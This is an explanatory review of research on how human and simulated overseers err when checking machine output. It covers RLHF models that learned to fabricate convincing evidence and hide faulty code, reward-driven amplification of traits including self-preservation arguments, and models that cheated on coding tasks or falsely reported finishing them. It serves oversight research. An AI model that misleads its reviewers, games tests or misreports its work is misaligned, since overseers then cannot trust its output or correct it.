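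The evaluators' comments suggest that arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, with fabricated evidence that sounded more plausible. They also suggest that faulty programs had become harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

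These results directly measure a harmful induced distribution, since the people and the questions stayed the same and only the answers changed. It is less certain that ordinary RLHF would produce the same answers. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut each passage to 482 tokens (word fragments), from an average of about 5,000. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. In most cases the model could not determine the right answer, so it could gain approval only by arguing more persuasively.

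Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they removed most of the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

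Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates reviewers who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some real supervision, but the original paper had not mentioned either restriction. The experiment is best read as evidence about training in which the model cannot easily improve its answers and the overseer cannot easily check them. Under those conditions, the increase in wrongly approved answers was large. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training meets those conditions.

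### Correct comparisons with an unwanted result

A search can also amplify a trait that the overseer never preferred. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to give two kinds of answer when a request contained the words "can you". About half of the answers were meant to be good and mention "AI", and the rest were meant to be poor and leave it out.

They then trained this model with ordinary RLHF. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four answers became a training pair. In 41% of pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. A survey with human labellers gave a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

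When two answers had nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But its comparisons recorded only which answer was better, not why, so the reward model still learned to favour the word as well as quality. After a model was trained on those scores, almost every answer it gave contained "AI", up from 19% at the start. Picking the best of 16 answers, without any further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%.

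Changing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four independent reward models that slightly penalized the word "AI" still picked answers containing it increasingly often as the number of candidates grew, because those answers were better. In a version of the experiment that needed no special words in the request, 45% of single answers contained "AI". If the search always picked such an answer when one was available, the share would be 70% for the best of two and 91% for the best of four. The measured shares were 65% and 82%, rising to 97% for the best of 16.

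The effect depends on how the trait relates to quality. When answers with the word were only slightly better, the best of 16 contained it 33% of the time, up from 11%. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, there was no increase. The same method amplified brand promotion, political propaganda and arguments for an AI system's self-preservation. Techniques meant to make reward models more robust slowed this amplification in some tests, but they also reduced the gain in quality.

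In this experiment, the final result can contain something nobody asked for even when individual comparisons are correct by the standard the overseer was given. Measuring the error rate on those comparisons would not reveal the problem. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between trait and quality into the model, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. They also found that the biased comparisons could affect models without such a link. In two of these models, the share of answers containing "AI" rose, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

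### Do the remaining mistakes become harder to spot?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. Training rewards work that human judges approve, so it removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they overlook. The paper concludes that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch, and that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research.

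A small calculation shows that the two parts of this conclusion need different support. Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones, so they catch 74 and miss 26. If training removes the kinds of error they caught, 8 easy and 18 hard errors remain. A new review at the same rates catches about 9 of these 26, so the detection rate falls from 74% to 35%, but the number of errors that escape also falls, from 26 to 17.

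Removing visible errors therefore makes the remaining errors harder to spot, but doesn't by itself make the reviewed work worse. The work gets worse only if training also creates new hidden errors, for example by teaching a model to disguise a weak result instead of fixing it. In this calculation, the reviewed work gets worse if more than ten of the 74 removed errors are replaced by hard-to-spot ones.

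Wen and colleagues measured something close to this replacement. Their models were wrong about as often after training as before, but people missed more of the mistakes. The criticism of their set-up matters because training is less likely to make mistakes harder to spot when the model can fix them instead. Results from their models trained on true correctness, and from the repeat of the experiment with full passages, suggest that replacement is less of a problem when models can become more accurate and the training signal rewards it.

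According to the paper, this problem is likely to be severe in safety research. Many safety research tasks, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one, have no clear standard of success. People can systematically misjudge such work, and waiting for a deployed system to fail may be too dangerous a way to discover their errors. The paper also predicts that AI systems will make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce more work than reviewers can examine carefully.

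The paper argues for these claims but does not test them. It cites measurements of misconduct by models that have since been replaced. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that errors occur, but not how many would get past a reviewer, and the paper describes many current errors as relatively easy to catch. Testing the comparison with human research would require giving reviewers human and automated research with known errors, without telling them which is which.

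## What do tests with simulated overseers show, and what do they leave out?

Testing a supervised search with real reviewers requires tasks with known answers and enough people to repeat each test many times. Many researchers avoid the expense by simulating the reviewer with a short program that looks up the right answer to each query and sometimes returns a wrong one instead.

### Why researchers simulate people

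Yu, Theisen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning*, tested a tool that helps engineers find security flaws in the code of the Firefox browser. A single run can require more than 5,000 file inspections, each of which may take hours. They wanted to compare several versions of the tool, with 30 runs of each, which was only feasible in simulation. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024), a study of design software, tested more than 100,000 combinations of settings.

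Researchers simulate overseers for reasons besides cost. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021) point out in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* that it is hard to isolate one bias in a real person, or to repeat an experiment with enough people to trust the result. A simulated person has exactly the flaws the researcher chose. The researcher also knows the right answers, so the benefit of oversight is easy to calculate.

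Simulations usually add mistakes by flipping each of the overseer's answers with a fixed probability, independently each time. This makes the errors random, so repeating a question helps in the simulation whether or not it would help with people.

### Searching for nearly everything

*FAST²* (Yu and Menzies, 2017) describes a program that helps researchers find the relevant papers for a literature review. HARMLESS, the Firefox tool, applies the same method to code. Both are for searches that should miss almost nothing.

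In the basic version of HARMLESS, an inspector reads files chosen at random until one is found to be vulnerable. HARMLESS then trains a classifier on the words in the inspected files and uses it to choose the next batch, which had 100 files in the simulations. At first it picks the files it classifies least confidently. Once the inspector has found ten vulnerable files, it switches to those most likely to be vulnerable. It also estimates how many vulnerable files the project contains and stops when the inspector has found 95% of that number.

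Firefox had 28,750 files, 271 of them known to be vulnerable. With an inspector who made no errors, the search found 95% of the vulnerable files after the inspector had read 21% of the code. Real inspectors are much less reliable, and Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that they miss 47% of defects. The simulated inspector therefore missed each vulnerable file with the same probability, set between 0% and 50%, but never raised a false alarm. At a 50% miss rate, median recall (the share of vulnerable files found) across vulnerability types fell from 96% to 48%.

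Recall fell almost exactly in line with the inspector's miss rate. It was 90% of its error-free level at a miss rate of 10%, and 70% at a miss rate of 30%. The number of inspections hardly changed. So the misses did not misdirect the search. The inspector recognised a random half of the vulnerable files inspected, which was still enough to train the classifier to identify such files.

The stopping rule would not have revealed the loss. The program stops when the inspector has found 95% of the estimated total, but it stopped with only 48% of the true total found, so its estimate must have been about half the true number. A team relying on that estimate would think it had missed only one vulnerable file in 20, when it had missed more than half.

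False alarms seem to cause a different problem, which is extra reading. The simulated reviewers in *FAST²* missed 30% of relevant papers, and only 70% of the papers they accepted were relevant. In the largest of four reviews, with 8,911 candidates, these errors lowered recall from 98% to 70% and raised the number of papers read from 500 to 1,480. Wrongly accepted papers probably led the classifier to recommend more papers like them.

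### Rechecking suspicious labels

HARMLESS includes a correction method called DISPUTE. After each batch, the classifier selects the files it rates most likely to be vulnerable from those one inspector has labelled clean, and a second inspector checks them. The program assigns 50 of these rechecks for every 100 new files. A more thorough version, DISPUTE(3), adds a third inspector if the second also finds nothing.

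Yu and colleagues compared DISPUTE with two other methods. One has a second inspector check every file labelled clean. The other, by Cormack and Grossman, waits until new discoveries become rare and then rechecks the files labelled clean before that point. The table gives the results for all vulnerability types combined, when every inspector misses half of the vulnerable files.

| Method | Vulnerable files found | Inspections, including rechecks |
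|---|---|---|
| No rechecking | 48% | 5,800 |
| Second check of every clean label | 70% | 11,700 |
| Cormack and Grossman | 65% | 4,000 |
| DISPUTE | 70% | 8,200 |
| DISPUTE(3) | 81% | 11,200 |

DISPUTE matches a full second check with 30% fewer inspections. If each inspector misses half of the vulnerable files, having a second inspector recheck every file labeled clean can raise recall from 50% to 75% of its error-free level. DISPUTE reached 74%, so the files it selected for rechecking included about 96% of those the first inspector missed.

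Cormack and Grossman's method found nearly as much as DISPUTE with half the work, partly because its own stopping rule ends the search earlier. It therefore seems suited to a team with few inspectors, but its performance was erratic. In a search for data-processing errors alone, it kept only 31% of the error-free recall, compared with 81% for DISPUTE.

The literature-review program uses an earlier version of the method, which also rechecks suspicious acceptances. When reviewers erred as described above, this version achieved on average 92% of the recall of an error-free review, compared with 80% for a majority vote among reviewers and 73% with no correction. In three of the four cases, it required about twice as much reading as an error-free review without rechecks.

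The majority vote had perfect precision, meaning that every paper it accepted was relevant. This result depends heavily on the reviewers making independent errors. In the largest review, each simulated reviewer wrongly accepted about one irrelevant paper in 280. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three reviewers accept a given irrelevant paper is about one in 27,000, and the review had fewer than 9,000 candidates. Real reviewers are more likely to misjudge the same borderline papers, so a real majority vote would probably accept some irrelevant ones.

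### When the misses have something in common

DISPUTE works only if the classifier picks out the missed files and the second inspector recognises what the first one overlooked. Both are easy when misses are random. For each file the first inspector misses, they catch a similar one, so a vulnerable file labelled clean stands out. The second inspector then has a fresh chance of getting it right.

In the Firefox data, 85 of the 271 vulnerable files had resource management errors, such as code that keeps using memory after releasing it. If all the inspectors never recognised these errors but caught everything else, they would miss about 31% of the vulnerable files. When misses are instead random, at a rate of 30%, DISPUTE recovers 90% of the error-free recall and DISPUTE(3) recovers 97%.

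With the shared blind spot, both would probably stay close to 69%. The classifier would learn from the inspectors' labels that files with resource management errors are clean, so it would rank them low and have no basis for flagging those labels as wrong. It might never select some of these files for inspection. If it did request a recheck, the second inspector would miss the same flaw.

This is a prediction, because neither study simulated misses of this kind. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated errors were random and that some types of vulnerability may be harder to find than others. The prediction could be too pessimistic. If files with different flaws use similar words, the classifier could still flag the overlooked type, and a second inspector with different training might recognise it.

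Even if the classifier works perfectly, the gain is smaller when the two inspectors tend to miss the same files. Suppose the first inspector misses half of the vulnerable files, and the second catches one in five of those instead of one in two. DISPUTE would then raise recall from 50% to 60% of its error-free level, compared with 74% in the simulation.

The "known truth" in these simulations also comes from people. The list of 271 vulnerable files draws on Mozilla's security announcements and on bug reports that two raters had sorted into vulnerabilities and other bugs. The raters agreed only moderately (0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A flaw that nobody has reported counts as clean code, so the simulation scores an inspector who overlooks it as correct. The test therefore leaves out errors that all experts share.

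### Choosing between designs

Engineers often must balance conflicting goals, such as low weight and low cost. Interactive optimisation programs generate a population of designs, improve it over many generations, and periodically ask a decision maker which designs look best. They learn a model of the person's preferences from the answers and use it to guide the search.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions*, simulated a person who scores a few designs at a time. They first measured how much error-free guidance from this person helps. On one standard problem with three goals, the nearest design the program found was typically 0.010 from the ideal design with guidance and 0.103 without.

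They then multiplied each score by a random number with an average of one. They reduced this noise to zero by the end of the search, to imitate someone who becomes more consistent while learning about the problem. Higher noise levels gave worse results. They did not simulate tiredness, which would have the opposite effect to learning. The experiment compared the noise levels only with one another, so it does not show how much error would cancel out the benefit of guidance.

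Li, Lai and Yao (2022), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*, used comparisons between pairs of designs and made mistakes more likely when the two were close in value. If the values differ by δ, the simulated person gives the wrong answer with probability

exp(−κδ),

where a larger κ means a more reliable person. One of their three algorithms coped with mild noise but did badly when the noise was heavy. The other two were hardly affected at any level.

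Oddly, though, the formula gives a probability of error close to one for two designs of almost equal value, when a real person would presumably do no worse than toss a coin. At the heaviest noise tested, κ = 1, the simulated person picks the worse of two designs 90% of the time if their values differ by 0.1. Asking again and taking the majority answer would make the wrong choice even more likely. These errors are therefore more damaging than random ones, and it is surprising that two algorithms withstood them.

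This is probably because the two algorithms made little use of the answers. Li and colleagues suggest that these searches depend less on preference information. They measured success by the distance from the ideal design to the nearest member of the final population, so a population that covers many different trade-offs can do well with hardly any guidance. A program that makes little use of its overseer's answers will be robust to the overseer's mistakes, but it also gains little from the overseer's good judgement. Running the same algorithms without a decision maker would show how much benefit the mistakes could have removed.

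### Simulating human-like preferences

López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015) proposed a more realistic "machine decision maker" with biases and inconsistencies taken from earlier research on decision-making. Shavarani and colleagues developed the idea using an S-shaped utility function (a formula for how satisfied a person is with a design) based on behavioural economics. For example, an extra hour of laptop battery life might matter little if the total is still only three hours, a great deal at around eight hours, and little again beyond 20.

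In tests on standard problems with two or three goals, neither of two leading algorithms consistently found the designs that the simulated person liked best. *An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm*, which proposes an alternative method, similarly reports that in research with machine decision makers, some leading algorithms are not robust to preferences and biases meant to represent those of real people.

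An S-shaped utility function isn't itself an error, though. If it describes what the person really wants, answers that follow it are correct, and the failure is in how the algorithm searches or learns. The test therefore shows that simple simulated people can make a program look better than it is, but it doesn't measure the effect of the overseer's systematic errors.

In some simulations, the program optimises different goals from those the person cares about. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) considers people who care about a goal that the program isn't optimising, or don't care about one that it is. The simulated person gives zero weight to the goals that don't matter to them. The proposed method detects these goals from the person's answers and removes them from the search, while adding goals that do matter. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives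 and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* extends the problem to people whose preferences change during the search.

Removing a goal is sensible if the person doesn't care about it. But a person might ignore a goal such as ease of repair only because the pictures on the screen don't show it. Their answers would be the same as if they didn't care about repair, so the program would stop optimising for it even though it mattered. The simulation would count this as a success because it treats the person's preferences as the true standard.

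### Short-sighted teachers

Simulated people also train robots through preference-based reinforcement learning, which works like RLHF except that the person compares two short clips of a robot instead of two written answers. Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel (2021) built a benchmark, B-Pref, to test this method with several kinds of imperfect teacher. One teacher gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.

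The short-sighted teacher's score for a clip with H steps is

γ¹ × r(H−1) + γ⁰ × r(H) + …, continuing back to the first step,

where r(t) is the true reward at step t, and each step further back counts for a fraction γ of the one after it. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight. Suppose one robot walks well for 40 steps and then stumbles for ten, earning a reward of 1 per step and then 0. Another shuffles along throughout and earns 0.5 per step. The first has the higher total, 40 against 25, but the teacher prefers the second by 5.0 to 3.4. The teacher will make the same mistake with any similar pair of clips, so the error is systematic.

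Flipping 10% of the answers markedly reduced performance. The formula for flipped labels suggests that errors at this rate require about 1.6 times as many comparisons, so collecting more should make up for some of the loss. But more answers from the short-sighted teacher would only make the program learn more reliably to value good endings.

How much harm the teacher's short-sightedness does depends on the task. If a robot walks steadily, the end of a clip looks much like the rest, so the teacher will rank most pairs correctly. Unlike the rate of random flips, this teacher's error rate isn't set in advance, so comparing the harm from each doesn't show which kind of error is worse. A fair comparison needs equal error rates, as in the experiments by Uy and by Burns and colleagues.

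### Neural networks as decision makers

Recent work replaces the simple formulas with trained models. Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, use two neural networks to simulate the decision maker. For each goal, the first network classifies a design's result as one that is satisfactory, needs to improve or could get worse. The second estimates how much the result should improve or could worsen. Other researchers can test their optimisation methods on the same simulated decision maker.

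Yadav and Deb add a small random variation to the second network's limits to represent human uncertainty. The variation is equally likely to raise or lower the requested change, so it doesn't favour any particular mistake. If it is only in the training examples, the finished network will return the same limits for the same design every time. Any errors the network has learned would then persist, although nobody chose them or measured their effect. Their companion report, *Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Following Stochastic Machine Learning-Based Decision-Makers* (2026), introduces a probabilistic version and applies it to four benchmark and four engineering problems.

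One proposed measure of success is how often the search ends with every goal rated as satisfactory or better. If the networks supply those ratings, a search that exploits a mistake in the networks will count as successful. The benchmark defines a target design for each problem, so researchers could avoid this by measuring how far the final design is from the target.

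## How do people err when they check a machine's output?

Unlike a simulated inspector, a real person also reacts to the machine, and two psychological tendencies could cause systematic errors. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for, notice and give weight to information that fits what one already believes, which may include the belief that the machine is usually right.

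### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can find a language model's mistakes on subjects they know little about. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly.

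For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read the model's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. About half of them also received guidance from the same model, a list of six questions they could research to check its answer.

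The guidance didn't help. People who received it got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Someone who always agreed with the model would have scored 75%, so oversight, if it had any effect, slightly lowered accuracy in both groups.

Doing research raised people's average confidence in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. Between the first estimate and the last, the odds people gave to the model's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

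The participants became more confident in wrong answers after checking them, but someone who weighs the evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in them after any check. Becoming more confident can still be reasonable in a single case. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer and checks one claim in it, which would hold up 95% of the time if the answer is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. If the claim holds up, 78% confidence is justified, even if the answer is wrong. But the claim fails in one out of five wrong cases, and confidence should then drop to 43%. Over all the wrong cases, confidence should average 71% after the check, down from 75%.

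Their comments suggest why. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support for the model, although they had little idea where to look for such evidence. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions in the guidance would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Confirmation bias fits these results well, but the experiment had no group that waited 20 minutes without doing research. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from thinking longer about the model's argument rather than from how people read their search results.

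The scores also suggest that people's errors were correlated, with most people getting the same questions right and the same questions wrong. If everyone had an independent 26% chance of error on every question, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. In the group without guidance, it was only 4 points. The statistical model that Recchia and colleagues fitted also supports this, because confidence in the correct answer varied nearly three times as much between questions as between people. The errors are probably persistent too, but nobody answered the same question twice, so the experiment can't show how many errors would have recurred.

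A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds ten people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored lower than 98% of those participants. Seeing the model's answer may therefore have pulled people towards the model's own score, though ten people is a very small group.

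Recchia and colleagues found no clear benefit from one simple kind of guidance, which they tested on two-choice questions with people who were not experts. They say this result reveals little about scalable oversight in general, the attempt to find ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Expert judges, or longer debates between models, might do better. The result is fairly firm for this particular guidance, since the spread of scores is consistent with a true gain of about one percentage point at most. The guidance was slightly harmful among the first 67 participants, but that difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer.

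### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging. People who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot or unaided people did. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. These results suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

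That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone judging an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. If a stronger model correctly answers every question the person knows, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

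The message counts don't prove that people worked this way. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. On the study's other test, QuALITY, people had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time, so they seldom knew the answer beforehand. The number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy on this test, yet people working with the model still did better than the model alone, a gain that deferral doesn't explain.

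Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with questions chosen so that few participants would know the answers. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with an older chatbot, which had been right on three of the four when asked directly. People who only talked to it got 69% right, significantly less than the chatbot's 75%. Those who first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers got 73%.

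Across both groups, people corrected 72 of the chatbot's 192 wrong answers but abandoned about 100 of its 576 right ones, so they made more harmful changes than useful ones. They erred both by accepting wrong answers and by rejecting right ones. In 20 of the 72 useful changes, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy where the chatbot had been wrong, but this finding was exploratory. Looking for contradictions will work less well when a model is consistently wrong.

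### Large errors that nobody corrected

In an experiment they describe in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova found that people intervened least where the machine was furthest from the truth. In 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. The students could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people. Recommendations from the two sources were almost identical and were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

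Some students could adjust the recommendation. When its error was large, they were less likely to adjust it, and their changes were smaller. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They also adjusted the statistical model's recommendations less often than nearly identical ones from people, which is consistent with automation bias.

One likely reason is that the students had only the profile to judge by. A recommendation is badly wrong when someone did unusually well or badly for a person with that profile, and the profile may not show this. That would explain why students left large errors alone, but not why they adjusted them less often than small ones.

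The students were most likely to fail to step in where it mattered most, so their failures were not strictly random. The experiment can't separate misplaced trust from a lack of information as the cause, and it doesn't show whether a student would make the same choice about the same profile again.

### Call workers who knew more than the machine

People can do much better when they have information that the machine lacks or has got wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. From August 2016, a program showed the workers a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault corrupted some of its inputs, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers later compared the scores the workers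 saw with the ones they should have seen.

The workers used the program but didn't follow it blindly. After its introduction, the share of the highest-risk cases they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Later events supported these decisions. Social workers who investigated cases in this range offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores and to 15% of the rest.

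The workers also resisted some scores that were too high. Above a certain level of risk, the program marked a case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. Workers sent on 66% of all marked cases for investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. For scores below the top range, they were not clearly able to spot overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key factor. The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the county's records, including the correct values where the program had misread data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The students at ETH had none of these advantages.

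This is good evidence, from real decisions with serious consequences that a laboratory can't easily imitate, that a machine's errors need not become the overseer's errors. However, the study judged workers' decisions against the score the program should have displayed, not the child's true risk. If the program's design led it to underrate the risk in some type of family, the corrected scores would do the same, and the study wouldn't reveal whether workers noticed. Because it pools the decisions of many workers, it also can't show whether their remaining mistakes were random slips or shared misjudgements.

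Reviews of the wider research differ in emphasis. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the evidence mixed and point to cases where people did catch a machine's errors. They argue that effective overseers must know enough about the situation, have the power to change the outcome, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The ETH students who could adjust recommendations had that power, but probably lacked the knowledge to use it well.

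### When faults are rare

As a machine improves, its checker sees fewer mistakes, and people are worse at noticing things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets that participants missed rose four-fold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

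The effect can be large for very rare targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a security-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice hazards once they became rare.

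Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually find fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting something and give up sooner when they see nothing. In some experiments, part of the effect also came from people habitually pressing the "nothing there" button too quickly.

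In a supervised search, a checker's error rate therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the question itself. Suppose a reviewer misses 8% of faulty outputs when half of all outputs are faulty, but 32% when only 1% are. Out of 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would miss 400 faults in the first case and 32 in the second, so the machine that produces fewer faults is still safer. But someone who had tested the reviewer on a half-faulty sample would expect only 8 missed faults in the second case.

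Software that marks suspicious areas could help with this by showing people where to look, but it also has effects of its own. *The message matters*, a study of computer-aided detection for breast cancer, reports that changing the program's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that researchers tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also led to more false alarms.

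In these experiments, the error rate shifts with context, and tends to do so in the same direction for everyone. Miss rates alone don't show whether people overlook the same targets each time.

### Careless slips or differences of opinion?

Lawyers face a similar question when they review documents that one side in a lawsuit may have to hand over to the other. Reviewers often disagree about which documents qualify, either because their opinions differ or because someone made a mistake. A second look would probably correct careless slips but not settle differences of opinion. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) attributed most of the disagreements they examined to human error rather than to documents on which reasonable lawyers could differ.

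Human error in this sense can still be systematic. A reviewer who has misunderstood the request may reject every document of a certain type, and each rejection will look like a plain mistake to an expert. Researchers can't distinguish such a misunderstanding from inattention by comparing two reviewers' decisions on a document. They would have to give the same reviewer the same documents again, or check whether the mistakes cluster on one type of document.

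The reviewer's place in the process also affects which mistakes matter. Grossman and Cormack (2021) cite evidence that when people screen documents already selected by software, they raise precision but lower recall. Suppose 1,000 documents qualify, and the software selects 800 of them along with 200 that don't. A reviewer who misjudges 10% of each group keeps 720 qualifying documents and 20 others. Precision rises from 80% to 97%, but recall falls from 80% to 72%. Screening can't recover the 200 qualifying documents that the software left out, because the reviewer never sees them.

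Grossman and Cormack were replying to a 2020 article by Keeling and colleagues, which argued that human lawyers are better than software at this work. They say the article contains a material error that puts its conclusions in doubt. Whoever is right, a review that improves one measure but lowers the other is clearly beneficial only if someone has decided how much each measure matters.

### Showing people the same picture twice

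Visual search researchers have run the test that the document studies lack. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, asked people to find a letter T among many Ls, showing them each display twice, in random order among hundreds of others. The same kind of test would distinguish Ana, who errs at random, from Ben, who repeats his mistakes.

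In displays where the T stood apart from other letters, people missed it about 22% of the time. They would miss the same T twice in about 5% of cases if their errors were random, and in about 22% if their errors were fully persistent. On average, the results were only 20% of the way from the random prediction to the persistent one. When the T was in a crowded cluster, people missed it 31% of the time, and the results were 30% of the way to the persistent prediction. Most misses were therefore random.

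The balance between random and systematic misses changes when targets are hard to see. Wolfe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with letters of varying contrast on a background that roughly imitated the texture of a breast X-ray. People made both kinds of miss, and the systematic ones came from the faint letters.

Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, examined what causes these repeated misses. Their 22 participants searched each display twice, and some displays contained two Ts. When both Ts were easy to see, people missed at least one on both showings in 4.8% of displays, about as often as chance predicts. When one T was faint, this rose to 17.8%. People missed the same T both times almost twice as often as chance predicts, but missed one T the first time and the other the second about as often as expected. The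 faint letter itself, rather than the display around it, therefore caused the repeated misses.

Such misses are systematic errors, because anyone who knows how faint a target is can predict them. Finding a letter is much simpler than judging a legal argument, though, so the share of errors that are random may not be the same for legal arguments. In the letter searches, people who missed a T could usually recognise it once someone pointed it out. Many of the participants who accepted a wrong answer about surgery or Lojban had looked at it for 20 minutes, so inattention is less likely to explain their mistakes.

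## Does adding more reviewers help?

Someone who researches a wrong answer for 20 minutes and still accepts it will probably accept it again on a second review. Another reviewer may reject it, so one remedy for persistent errors is to ask several reviewers and follow the majority. This helps less when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers. It assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that reviewers are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time on a panel of nine and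 98% of the time on a panel of 25.

Keeping reviewers apart is not enough to make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in court. Jurors all hear the same evidence, so if it points to the wrong person, adding jurors brings in no evidence that would correct the mistake.

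### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

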